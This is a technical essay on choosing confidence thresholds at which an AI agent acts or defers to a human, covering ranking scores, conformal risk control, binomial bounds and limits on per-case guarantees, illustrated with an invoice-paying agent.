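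Temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence when there are three or more options. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, the first case has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their top probabilities are 57.6% and 51.2%. Dividing the logits by 3 gives 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second case now ranks first. Such swaps happen only with particular patterns of logits, and can't happen with only two options.

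To test whether a better ranking is possible, Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, this network learned little beyond what the classifier's own confidence already showed. On CIFAR-100 it predicted errors much better than the confidence scores did, so those scores left out useful information.

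For language models, the gap depended strongly on the questions. Averaged over all action rates, it was 0.107 for Gemma 3 4B on a broad knowledge test, but 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The overall gap fell to 0.082 for the 12B version. The gap also depends on accuracy, so the larger model's ranking may have improved by less than the drop implies.

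The gap also grew when the test data differed from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the CIFAR-10 photos with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts, and the curve fell further below the perfect one as the corruption got worse. The gap was also larger on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system. The classifiers made more errors and got worse at giving those errors low scores.

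### Scores that rank cases better

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, describes the best possible ranking. Let p_right(x) be the probability density of an input x among the cases the agent gets right, and p_wrong(x) its density among the cases the agent gets wrong. Of all rules that defer the same share of right cases, the one that accepts the fewest wrong cases is to act when p_right(x)/p_wrong(x) is above a cut-off. Heng and Soh use this likelihood ratio to design confidence scores. It is related to the probability of being right by

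odds of being right, given x = likelihood ratio × overall odds of being right.

For the 10,000 invoices, the overall odds that a proposal is right are 9,295 to 705, or about 13 to 1. If an invoice's features are five times as common among right proposals as among wrong ones, its odds are about 66 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Because the overall odds are the same for every invoice, ranking by the likelihood ratio is the same as ranking by the true probability in Chow's rule. Comparing each new case with past successes and failures is therefore another way to estimate that ranking.

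One of Heng and Soh's scores does this with the classifier's internal features. It measures how far a new case is from the nearest training cases the classifier got right and from the nearest ones it got wrong. They tested it with an image model on ImageNet and six related sets, including sketches and corrupted photos. The average normalised area was 0.225, compared with 0.474 for a standard nearest-neighbour score that doesn't separate successes from failures. But the difference between the two largest logits, which takes very little computation, did better at 0.200. Combining it with the new score gave 0.163.

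The gains were much smaller on text. For classifying product reviews under shift, the best combination had a normalised area of 0.387, compared with 0.401 for the model's highest probability. The method also needs plenty of labelled data. On ImageNet, with about one labelled image per class, the combined score did no better than the logit difference alone. Heng and Soh didn't test language-model agents.

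Self-verification, where the model judges its own answer, needs no training. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared this with two scores based on the log-probability of the answer's tokens, one using the average per token and the other the total. These are the results for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions:

| Score | Error at 80% action rate | Error at 50% action rate | Action rate at 10% error | Area |
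|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% | 0.364 |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 0.143 |
| Total log-probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% | 0.154 |

The first two rows use the same answers, so the improvement comes entirely from ranking. Calibration got worse, with expected calibration error rising from 0.166 to 0.239.

On TruthfulQA, self-verification reduced Qwen-7B's error at an 80% action rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while total log-probability reduced it to 37.5%. With self-verification, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions at an error rate of 20% or less. TinyLlama's self-verification scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, and 81.6% of the answers in its highest-scoring half were wrong. One possible explanation in the paper is that a model may notice fragile reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood.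 All five models in the study were small, so the numbers may not apply to current agents.

Researchers have drawn the same curves for agents that use tools. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores an agent's actions with the log-probabilities of a second model, for cases where the agent's own are unavailable. On 2,388 function calls, accepting only the higher-scoring half raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.3%. On 149 complete runs of agent tasks, it raised accuracy from 77.2% to 86.7%. Both results are better than deferring at random, but even the second leaves an error rate of 13%.

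### How the curve can mislead

The error rate at the left end of the curve, where an operator with a strict target has to work, is estimated from very few errors. In *Proxy Confidence*, the 13% error rate for half of the 149 runs comes from ten failures in about 75 runs. Three fewer failures would have made it 9%, and three more would have made it 17%. A curve that starts at zero is weak evidence too, because the first few answers can easily all be right by luck. The operator needs a confidence bound on the error rate at the point they intend to use, as well as the curve.

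Those few errors also have a large effect on the area. A formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) weights each error by ln(1/u), where u is the share of cases that score at least as high. An error at the top 1% mark gets a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle gets 0.7. With the ten invoices, moving the first error from third place to first raises the area from 0.187 to 0.337, which is worse than a random order would give, although the AUROC of 0.62 is still better than chance.

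*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in real data. Of two methods compared on CIFAR-10, the one with lower accuracy and poorer ranking scored better on area. Four of the better method's 446 errors produced the first four peaks of its curve, up to an action rate of about 27%. The most confident errors were on photos that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes may have decided the comparison.

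Traub and colleagues propose averaging the joint error rate over all action rates instead. An error's weight then falls steadily from 1 at the top of the ranking to 0 at the bottom. If q is accuracy, the new area is

(1 − AUROC) × q × (1 − q) + ½ × (1 − q)²,

so it always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Switching to it changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

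Both areas still average over action rates the operator will never use. In the ARC-Challenge results, self-verification has a smaller area than the total log-probability (0.143 against 0.154), but the two curves cross, and at an 80% action rate self-verification has the higher error rate (27.1% against 23.5%). An operator who can review only a fifth of the cases would therefore do better with the total log-probability. One who can accept at most 10% errors would do better with self-verification, which lets the model answer 46% of the questions instead of 33%.

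## Choosing the threshold with a finite-sample guarantee

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to take the lowest one on the curve at which the error rate on labelled cases meets the target. Suppose an operator has 999 labelled invoices and wants a selective error rate of at most 1%. They lower the threshold while the observed rate stays within 1%. If 700 invoices end up above the threshold, up to 7 of them can be wrong.

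This rule misses its target about half the time. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested it on models that choose which of five things a user is asking for. They treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, drew 1,000 at random with replacement to set the threshold, and then measured the error rate at that threshold on all 2,000. They repeated this 10,000 times for each model and target. Wherever the model had to defer some cases to meet the target, the rule missed it in 39% to 53% of the draws. The share of draws that missed the target was clearly above 5% in 147 of 190 evaluations for this rule, and in none for Learn then Test, a procedure described below.

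One reason is that the operator stops lowering the threshold just as the observed error rate reaches the target. The true rate is then close to the target, and about as likely to be above it as below.

The other reason is selection. Suppose the true error rate at some threshold is 1.5%. A sample of 700 cases would still show 7 errors or fewer about 18% of the time. If the operator tried ten such thresholds, each on a separate sample, the chance that at least one showed 7 errors or fewer would be about 86%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the effect is smaller, but the operator still picks a threshold partly because its calibration cases happened to contain few errors. Future cases won't be selected this way, so the observed rate understates the true error rate.

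Uddin and Bauer (2026) saw the same thing in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, where they sent school mathematics questions to either a cheap language model or an expensive one. They counted an error when the cheap model was wrong and the expensive one would have been right. A threshold tuned to keep the error rate below 30% among questions sent to the cheap model had a 31.7% error rate on the test questions. A threshold chosen with an exact statistical bound had a 28.0% error rate, but sent only 37% of the questions to the cheap model, compared with 60% for the tuned threshold. The tuned threshold's error rate was measured on only about 670 test questions, so the small excess over 30% could be due to chance.

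*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) points out that such failures contradict no theorem, because the simple rule never had a guarantee. The harm comes when people mistake the operator's target for a guarantee. Three kinds of procedure do give a guarantee, but they don't all bound the same error rate.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the standard form of conformal prediction, needs a score for every possible answer to a case, lower when the answer fits better. One minus the model's probability for that answer would do. The operator computes this score for the right answer in each of the n calibration cases, sorts the scores, and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where

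k = (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.

The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off. With 999 calibration cases and an alpha of 1%, k is 990, so the right answer scores above the cut-off in nine calibration cases. By the earlier ranking argument, if a new invoice is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 99%.

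An agent that acts only when the set contains a single answer therefore has a joint error rate of at most 1%. However, its selective error rate could reach 1.4% if it acts on 70% of invoices, and 20% if it acts on 5%.

The sets can also be too large to use. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports sets averaging 1.67 classes at a 10% target, but an agent can't both pay an invoice and hold it. The paper recommends bounding the error of single predictions when the system has to make one choice.

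*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* calculates the highest confidence level at which the set shrinks to the agent's most frequent answer, instead of fixing alpha in advance. This "reliability level" is the number of calibration cases where that answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. It comes from conformal prediction, but it is only an estimate, because the operator calculates the level from the same data that is supposed to support it. By the paper's calculation, it overstates the true accuracy in 40% to 47% of calibration samples. Proper 95% lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the reliability level.

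### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as the rule gets stricter. For an agent, the loss on a case is 1 if the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse. The procedure then takes the lowest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha,

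where errors are the calibration cases on which the agent would have acted wrongly. With 999 cases and a 1% target, it tolerates 9 errors, since 10/1,000 is exactly 1%. In practice, the operator sorts the agent's wrong proposals by score and sets the threshold just above the tenth highest.

To prove the bound for this kind of loss, we pool the next invoice with the 999 old ones. The agent pays the new invoice wrongly only if the proposal is wrong and scores above the tenth-highest error in the calibration data, which would put it among the ten highest-scoring errors of all 1,000 invoices. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a wrong payment is at most 10 in 1,000. The formula adds 1 because the new invoice may itself be an error.

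The guarantee bounds the joint error rate only on average over calibration samples, with no margin. If the cases are independent, no two have the same confidence score, and the agent makes many errors at low thresholds, about 46% of calibration samples give a threshold whose true joint error rate is above 1%, and 5% give one whose rate is above about 1.6%. The selective error rate is higher still, since nine errors in 700 payments is already 1.3%.

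An agent that always defers also satisfies a joint-error bound, and the procedure falls back on always deferring when it has too little data. With 999 cases, the strictest target that still lets the agent act is (0 + 1)/1,000, or 0.1%. Under any stricter target, the agent never acts, however good it is.

The bound holds even if the confidence score carries no information about whether a proposal is right. The agent in the main example is wrong on 7.05% of its 10,000 proposals. If its scores were random numbers, conformal risk control would let it pay about 14% of the invoices. The joint error rate would be 1%, which meets the bound, but 7.05% of the payments would still be wrong. Gu and colleagues prove that deferring improves accuracy only if the threshold accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The invoice agent's actual threshold meets this condition, accepting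 74% of its right proposals and 15% of its wrong ones.

The same procedure can't be applied directly to the selective error rate, because that rate can rise with the threshold, as it did from 14.3% to 33.3% for the ten invoices. For losses that can rise like this, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues construct cases where the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their repair replaces each loss with its largest value at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but wastes much of the data unless the loss was already nearly monotone.

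*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. A monotone loss makes the choice of threshold stable when one case is left out, and this stability implies the bound. Other procedures could therefore have a guarantee if they are shown to be stable. A selective error rate calculated from a handful of high-scoring cases is unlikely to be stable, since one case can change it a lot.

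### Exact binomial bounds

To bound the selective error rate directly, the operator can count errors among only the cases the agent acts on. If the operator fixes a threshold before looking at any labels, and the cases are independent, every acted-on case has the same probability R of being wrong, where R is the true selective error rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that each calibration case is deferred, acted on correctly or acted on wrongly, with fixed probabilities. Given that the agent acted on n of them, the number of errors E therefore has a binomial distribution with n trials and error probability R.

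The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the error rate U at which E or fewer errors would have probability delta:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ E) = delta.

If the true rate were above U, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than a fraction delta of the time. U is therefore at least as high as the true rate with probability 1 − delta or more. The operator can certify the threshold if U is at most alpha, which is the same as checking that

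P(Binomial(n, alpha) ≤ E) ≤ delta.

With 700 acted-on cases, a 1% target and a delta of 5%, two errors pass, because an agent with a true error rate of 1% would do that well only 2.9% of the time. Three errors fail, at 8.1%. For the same 999 invoices, the number of errors an operator can accept therefore depends heavily on the promise they want to make:

| Guarantee for a 1% target | Errors tolerated |
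|---|---|
| Joint error rate, in expectation | 9 among 999 cases |
| Joint error rate, with 95% probability | 4 among 999 cases |
| Selective error rate, with 95% probability | 2 among 700 acted-on cases |

The middle row applies the binomial test to all 999 cases. Most of the drop from 9 to 2 comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with 95% probability instead of on average.

The test is strict enough to turn away many good agents. Here is how often an agent would pass with 700 acted-on cases at a threshold fixed in advance:

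| True selective error rate | Observed rate at most 1% (7 errors) | Binomial test (2 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 32% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.9% |
| 1.5% | 18% | 0.2% |

If the agent makes no errors at all, the condition becomes (1 − alpha)^n ≤ delta, or

n ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − alpha).

Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 cases in which the agent acted and made no errors. Certifying 0.1% requires 2,995. With no errors, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the target error rate. For the 1% target, one error raises the requirement to 473 cases, two raise it to 628 and three to 773. Only cases in which the agent acts count, so if it acts on 70% of invoices, the operator would need to label about 430 invoices to certify 1% and about 4,280 to certify 0.1%, even if the agent made no errors.

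The formula is also valid only if the cases are independent. If the agent misreads a supplier's template, twenty invoices on that template are closer to one case than to twenty. Dong and Shinnou list exchangeability as their assumption, but their proof uses independence.

The choice of bound matters as well. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds a margin of

√(ln(1/delta) / (2n))

to the observed error rate. With 700 cases the margin is 4.6 percentage points, so no record could certify a 1% target. That would take 14,979 cases without an error, fifty times as many as the exact bound needs. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* compared nine families of bounds and found the same weakness on a dataset with 134 calibration cases, where Hoeffding-type bounds were unusable for limits below 20%. A bound that also drew on data from a related task could certify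 a 10% limit, at an action rate of 18.5%.

### Searching for the lowest threshold that passes

So far the threshold has been fixed in advance, but the operator wants the lowest one that passes. For the joint error rate, this search needs no statistical correction, because lowering the threshold can only add errors. For the selective error rate, the search brings back the selection problem, because each test wrongly certifies a bad threshold up to 5% of the time and every extra test adds another chance of that mistake.

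The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides delta by the number of thresholds tested. With 100 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.05% significance level instead of 5%. That requires at least 757 cases in which the agent acted, with no errors, so an operator with only 700 cannot certify any threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* runs fewer tests. It sorts the m calibration cases by score and tests the middle score as the threshold. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. This takes about log₂(m) tests, each with an equal share of delta. For 999 cases, that is ten tests at 0.5% each. At that level, a threshold with 700 acted-on cases passes only if none of them are errors.

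With more data, this correction makes little difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and set the maximum error rate to 1% and delta to only 0.1%. The classifier labeled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

This algorithm always returns a threshold, even when none meets the target, so the operator has to check the bound that comes with it. Its proof also adds up the failure probabilities as if all the thresholds had been fixed beforehand, although each one depends on the results of earlier tests. This did no visible harm in Brom and Weigang's experiments, where the algorithm missed its target in at most 0.4% of draws, when 5% was allowed.

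*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that avoids dividing delta. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the true error rate is above alpha. The operator fixes the order of the tests without looking at the calibration labels, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The operator then tests each threshold at the full delta, stops at the first one whose hypothesis is not rejected, and uses the threshold just before it.

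This works because the procedure can't certify any threshold whose true error rate is above alpha unless the first such threshold in the order passes its test. That happens with probability at most delta, no matter how many thresholds come later.

The method's weakness is that a failure at an early threshold ends the search. If the operator starts at a threshold with 299 acted-on cases, one error among them is enough, even if the next thousand cases are all correct. Starting at a threshold with 628 cases would allow two errors, but the operator has to choose the starting point before seeing the labels. The operator can also start from several thresholds and split delta among them.

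Brom and Weigang's results show how much less often an agent can act alone under these guarantees. They set a target of 99% accuracy on requests in Portuguese and used 1,000 calibration cases. They tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model, and Laya, an open model they fine-tuned for the task.

| Rule | Jev: draws missing target | Jev: action rate | Laya: draws missing target | Laya: action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
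| Lowest threshold with observed accuracy of 99% | 38.6% | 84.8% | 40.8% | 95.3% |
| Learn then Test | 1.4% | 33.8% | 1.9% | 85.1% |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | 0.2% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 77.6% |

The guarantee lowers Laya's action rate by about ten percentage points and Jev's by more than fifty. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers have a probability of exactly 1.00. Any threshold that lets Jev act therefore accepts at least those answers. Jev's average action rate is 33.8%, so in more than half of the draws, Learn then Test must have certified no threshold and Jev deferred every case. Brom and Weigang count such draws as meeting the target.

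In this experiment, the calibration cases and the population match by design. When Brom and Weigang tried the rules on two sets of about 3,000 new requests, every rule with a bound, including Learn then Test, missed its target in two of six cases.

One shortcut is to test every threshold at the full delta and take the lowest that passes, even if stricter ones failed. Brom and Weigang prove that this gives the same threshold as the step-by-step search only when no threshold passes below one that fails. When they tested the shortcut with a slightly different bound, it missed the target in at most 3.7% of draws, so it seems fairly safe in practice, but it has no general proof. Uddin and Bauer also use the shortcut, and defend it by checking that, in over 99% of steps, raising the threshold did not raise the observed error rate. This is evidence from one sample and doesn't replace a proof.

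### Whether a certificate can be obtained at all

An agent can be safe and still fail the test for lack of data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the chance of passing the "availability" of a certificate and show how to calculate it beforehand. The operator first finds e*, the largest number of errors the test tolerates among n acted-on cases. If the true selective error rate is r, then

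availability = P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ e*).

The 32% in the earlier table assumes a true error rate of 0.5% and a 1% limit. To raise that figure to 80%, the operator would need roughly 1,900 acted-on cases instead of 700.

Priye and colleagues' examples use a 10% limit, a delta of 5% and an availability of 80%. If the true error rate is 5%, one certificate requires 179 cases in which the agent acted. An operator who wants a separate certificate for each of several groups, such as each tool an agent can call, has to split delta among the groups so that all the certificates hold at once.

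| Groups | True error rate | Acted-on cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of cases each group needs grows slowly with the number of groups, although fifty groups still need 22,500 in total. The gap between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. At a true rate of 9%, the fifty groups need about 670,000 cases. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a gap of one point instead of five requires at least 25 times as much data.

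If the score ranks cases well, an operator can widen the gap by raising the threshold, but this leaves fewer acted-on cases for the test. The operator can also merge small groups, which gives each certificate more data but makes it less specific. Priye and colleagues searched for the merges that would certify the most traffic. When the true error rates were known, the best merges certified an average of 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than forming groups of similar size. When error rates were estimated from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points, partly because the search favoured merges whose estimates were low by chance. Choosing among candidate merges on separate data raised the gain to 6.0 points. Against a stronger baseline, which also balanced group sizes but ordered the groups at random, the average gain was 2.1 points and the median was zero.

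### Which error rate methods for language models bound

Recent methods for language models mostly combine a familiar confidence score with one of these procedures. Their papers all promise to control "risk" or "errors", but they mean different rates:

| Method | What it bounds | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box certification | Chance that the set misses every acceptable answer | In expectation |
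| Conformal aggregation of reasoning chains | Joint error rate | In expectation |
| COIN | Selective error rate | With probability 1 − delta |
| CIC | Selective error rate | With probability 1 − delta |
| Conformal routing | Selective rate of avoidable errors | With probability 1 − delta |

Gu and colleagues' method, the second in the table, samples several chains of reasoning, weights their answers by quality and uses the winning answer's share of the vote as the confidence score. It then sets the threshold using conformal risk control.

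Wang, Duan and colleagues' *COIN* uses Clopper-Pearson to bound the selective error rate of question-answering models. In their comparison, it kept more of the acceptable answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method that controls the expected share of wrong answers among those it selects. COIN starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until one fails, then uses the last one that passed. This stopping rule is enough to make a correction for multiple tests unnecessary, for the same reason as in Learn then Test, though Wang and colleagues instead argue that no correction is needed because the true error rate usually rises as the threshold is loosened. The formula can't work exactly as written, because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers to pass even if all are right, so the search would stop at the first one. An implementation has to start at a threshold that accepts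 enough answers to be able to pass.

The printed algorithm for Dong and Shinnou's method, CIC, does not match its theorem. The theorem covers a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at delta/K. The algorithm instead tests every observed score at the full delta and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, which is the shortcut without a general proof. To get the stated guarantee, an operator should either divide delta as the theorem does or stop testing at the first failure.

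## Testing whether the bound holds for a single decision or kind of action

All the guarantees so far are averages over cases, so they can hold while one kind of action goes badly wrong. Suppose the 7,000 payments were split more unevenly between suppliers than before, and the agent gave every one of them a confidence score of 98.5%:

| Supplier | Payments | Wrong | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
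| Known | 6,650 | 35 | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| New | 350 | 70 | 20% | 98.5% |
| All | 7,000 | 105 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

All 7,000 payments got a score of 98.5%, and 98.5% of them were right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of payment. A threshold of 98.5% or less lets every payment through, and a higher one stops them all. If the operator fixed the threshold in advance and the cases are independent, the binomial upper bound on the selective error rate is 1.8%, with 95% confidence. That bound is correct, but the error rate for new suppliers is eleven times as high.

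Here the operator can defer every invoice from a new supplier. The agent then pays 6,650 invoices instead of 7,000, and its errors fall from 105 to 35. But the invoices from known suppliers could include another group with a high error rate, defined by a feature nobody has thought to check. To rule that out, the operator would need a bound that holds for each individual invoice.

### Why no method can promise this for every input

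Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that such a bound is out of reach without further assumptions. The theorem is about prediction sets built from n independent labelled cases. Suppose a method promises, for every possible distribution of the data and almost every input x, that

P(the set contains the right answer, given input x) ≥ 1 − alpha.

Some inputs, such as any exact value of a continuous measurement, have probability zero. If the number of possible answers is finite, then for almost every such input, the set includes each possible answer, even an absurd one, with probability at least 1 − alpha. With ten possible answers and an alpha of 10%, the sets for these inputs contain at least nine answers on average.

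*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves the corresponding result for numerical answers. With probability 1, a method that meets this guarantee returns sets of unbounded length at inputs arbitrarily close to any input that never repeats. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives both results from classical testing theory. It shows that, when the number of possible answers is finite, any valid method's sets at such an input are on average at least as large as those of a method that ignores the data and returns the full set of answers with probability 1 − alpha and the empty set otherwise.

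The proof compares two worlds that look the same to the operator. They differ only in a small region around the next invoice, so rare that 999 calibration cases will almost certainly include none from it. The right answer for invoices in this region is "pay" in the first world and always "hold" in the second. The method has to include "hold" in the second world with probability at least 1 − alpha. Since the calibration data are almost always the same in both worlds, it has to do so in the first world too. The same argument works for any other answer.

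The region has to be rare enough to be missing from the data. Statisticians call an exact input with positive probability an atom. Any region around an atom is at least as probable as the atom itself, and with enough data the operator will see the atom many times.

### What follows for an agent that acts or defers

None of these three papers covers rules that act or defer, but their argument can be adapted. Suppose the possible answers are "the proposal is right" and "the proposal is wrong", and the set contains only "right" when the agent acts and both answers when it defers. The set then misses the truth exactly when the agent acts and is wrong. If the joint error rate is at most alpha for every input, Vovk's theorem implies that the set contains "wrong" with probability at least 1 − alpha for an input that never repeats. The set contains "wrong" only when the agent defers, so the agent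 must defer at least that often, however good its proposals are.

A promise about the selective error rate is even more restrictive. Suppose every proposal in the rare region is wrong. If the agent ever acts there, its selective error rate there is 100%, so it must never do so. The operator can't rule this case out, so the agent can't act on such inputs in practice either. If the promise may fail for 5% of calibration samples, the agent can act on these inputs for only about that share of samples.

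| Promise for every input | Chance that the agent acts on an input that never repeats |
|---|---|
| Joint error rate at most 1.5% | At most 1.5% |
| Selective error rate at most 1.5%, always | 0% |
| Selective error rate at most 1.5%, for 95% of calibration samples | At most 5% |

The same argument applies almost unchanged when we account for invoices being digital files, which means there are only finitely many of them and each has some positive probability. If an exact invoice has probability q, it appears among n calibration cases with probability at most nq, so for the first promise the agent can act on it with probability at most alpha + nq. With 999 cases and a one-in-a-million invoice, that raises the limit from 1.5% to 1.6%.

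The error rate on a single input can be tested if that input really does repeat, though few agents see many such inputs. An operator might receive the same bill from thousands of customers' accounts, showing the agent nothing but a fixed monthly fee. If the agent handled 199 independent copies of this bill without an error, a binomial test would certify an error rate of at most 1.5% with 95% confidence.

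### Promising it for every large group

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a share m of all cases, however the group is defined.

There is a crude way to get this. If the method misses the right answer in at most alpha × m of all cases, then even if every miss falls in one group, the rate in that group is at most alpha × m / m, or alpha. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical answers and inputs that never repeat, nothing much better is possible. Let L(q) be the shortest average length of sets with set coverage q, for someone who knows the true distribution. Any method that keeps the promise has

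average length ≥ minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − alpha)/(1 − c × alpha) × L(1 − c × alpha × m).

At c = 1, the right-hand side is the length the crude method would need. Smaller values of c correspond to even longer sets that the method sometimes replaces with an empty set.

A short argument that isn't in the paper gives a similar limit for an agent. Suppose the threshold is fixed and the agent acts wrongly on a share w of all cases. Those cases can be put in a group, with others added if needed to bring the group's share up to m. If the details of each invoice determine whether the proposal is right, the promise covers this group. Its joint error rate is w/m, so w can be at most alpha × m. The limit is the same if chance also plays a part and no invoice repeats, because the operator then can't distinguish chance from unseen details.

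To guarantee an alpha of 1.5% within every group that makes up at least 5% of invoices, the joint error rate over all invoices would have to be at most 0.075%. The agent in the main example has a joint error rate of 1.05%, which is 14 times that limit. Conformal risk control would need 1,333 calibration cases to allow any action at that target.

The guarantee becomes more useful if it covers only some kinds of group, such as cases that resemble each other. Barber and colleagues measure how rich a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. The collection of all balls in d-dimensional space has VC dimension d + 1. They show that sets can be nearly as short as the best ones of the same form if the VC dimension is far below m × n / (ln n)². With m at 5% and 999 calibration cases, that expression is about 1, so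 the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100,000 cases, it is about 38.

They also prove that if the collection of groups has a VC dimension of 2n + 2 or more, where n is the number of labelled cases, a promise that must hold for all exchangeable data is as hard to keep as one covering every group. With 999 labelled cases, the collection of all balls in 1,999 dimensions reaches that limit. Language models often represent a text by several thousand numbers, so a promise about "all invoices similar to this one" can be uninformative if similarity means distance between those representations.

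### Assumptions that would give a bound for each case

The theorems rule out a useful guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, but an operator can get a useful guarantee by making an assumption about the distribution. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists three ways to do so: knowing the true distribution, postulating one as Bayesian statisticians do, or having an input that repeats.

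Linear regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance is a familiar example of a postulated form. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, the textbook prediction interval has exactly the promised coverage at every input, even one never seen before. The linear model lets the operator learn about a new input from all the others. For an agent, the counterpart would be a formula for the chance of error based on the supplier, the amount and so on, with coefficients estimated from the log. If the formula leaves out whatever makes new suppliers risky, the bound for their invoices is wrong.

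A weaker assumption is that the chance of error changes gradually between similar inputs. Suppose the operator has certified an average error rate of at most 1% in a group of invoices, and assumes that no two of them differ by more than half a percentage point in their chance of error. Each invoice then has a chance of error of at most 1.5%. Lei and Wasserman also rely on smoothness, dividing the inputs into small cells and calibrating within each one. As the data grow and the cells shrink, the coverage of the prediction sets at each input approaches the target, provided the distribution is regular enough.

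Testing the bound in small cells takes a lot of data. Splitting four features into five ranges each makes 625 cells. If each cell needs 199 cases without an error to certify an error rate of at most 1.5%, the operator needs over 124,000 cases in which the agent acted, spread evenly over the cells. Correcting for 625 tests raises that number further.

The calibration data can't confirm the smoothness assumption either. If they could, the operator could check the assumption first and then issue the bound, but Vovk proved that kind of guarantee impossible. The operator has to justify the assumption from knowledge of how invoices go wrong. There is often reason to doubt it for an agent that reads documents, because one changed digit can make a payment wrong.

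### What the chance of a single error can mean

Suppose that of the 350 payments to new suppliers, 100 had a matching purchase order and 2 of those were wrong, while 68 of the other 250 were wrong. Another new supplier then sends an invoice with a matching purchase order. The error rate is 1.5% among all payments, 20% among payments to new suppliers, and 2% among payments to new suppliers with a matching purchase order. All three rates are correct, and the payment for this invoice belongs to all three groups.

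Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the group far enough leaves only this invoice, for which there is no past error rate. If the invoice's details fully determine whether the payment is right, the chance of error given those details is either 0 or 1, and the operator doesn't know which.

"The probability that this action is wrong" can mean the error rate in a named group of actions, the output of a statistical model or someone's degree of belief. Calibration data alone can support only the first, so an operator who reports a 1.5% chance of error should say which group it refers to.

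### Separate thresholds for fixed groups

The most direct way to get a guarantee for particular groups is to calibrate within each one. The conformal version is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The operator divides the cases into groups, computes a threshold from each group's calibration cases, and applies that threshold to new cases in the same group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds within each group under exchangeability, because cases that are exchangeable overall remain exchangeable within a group, so the ranking argument can be repeated for each one. The operator has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration labels, or the selection problem returns.

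Vovk tested the idea on a spam filter, using 999 calibration messages and a target of 5% errors, where an error meant that the prediction set missed the true label. A single threshold gave errors on 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. Calibrating the two labels separately brought both rates to about 5.1%. A prediction-set method can group by the true label because it tests every possible label in turn, but an agent's threshold can depend only on what is known before it acts, such as the supplier.

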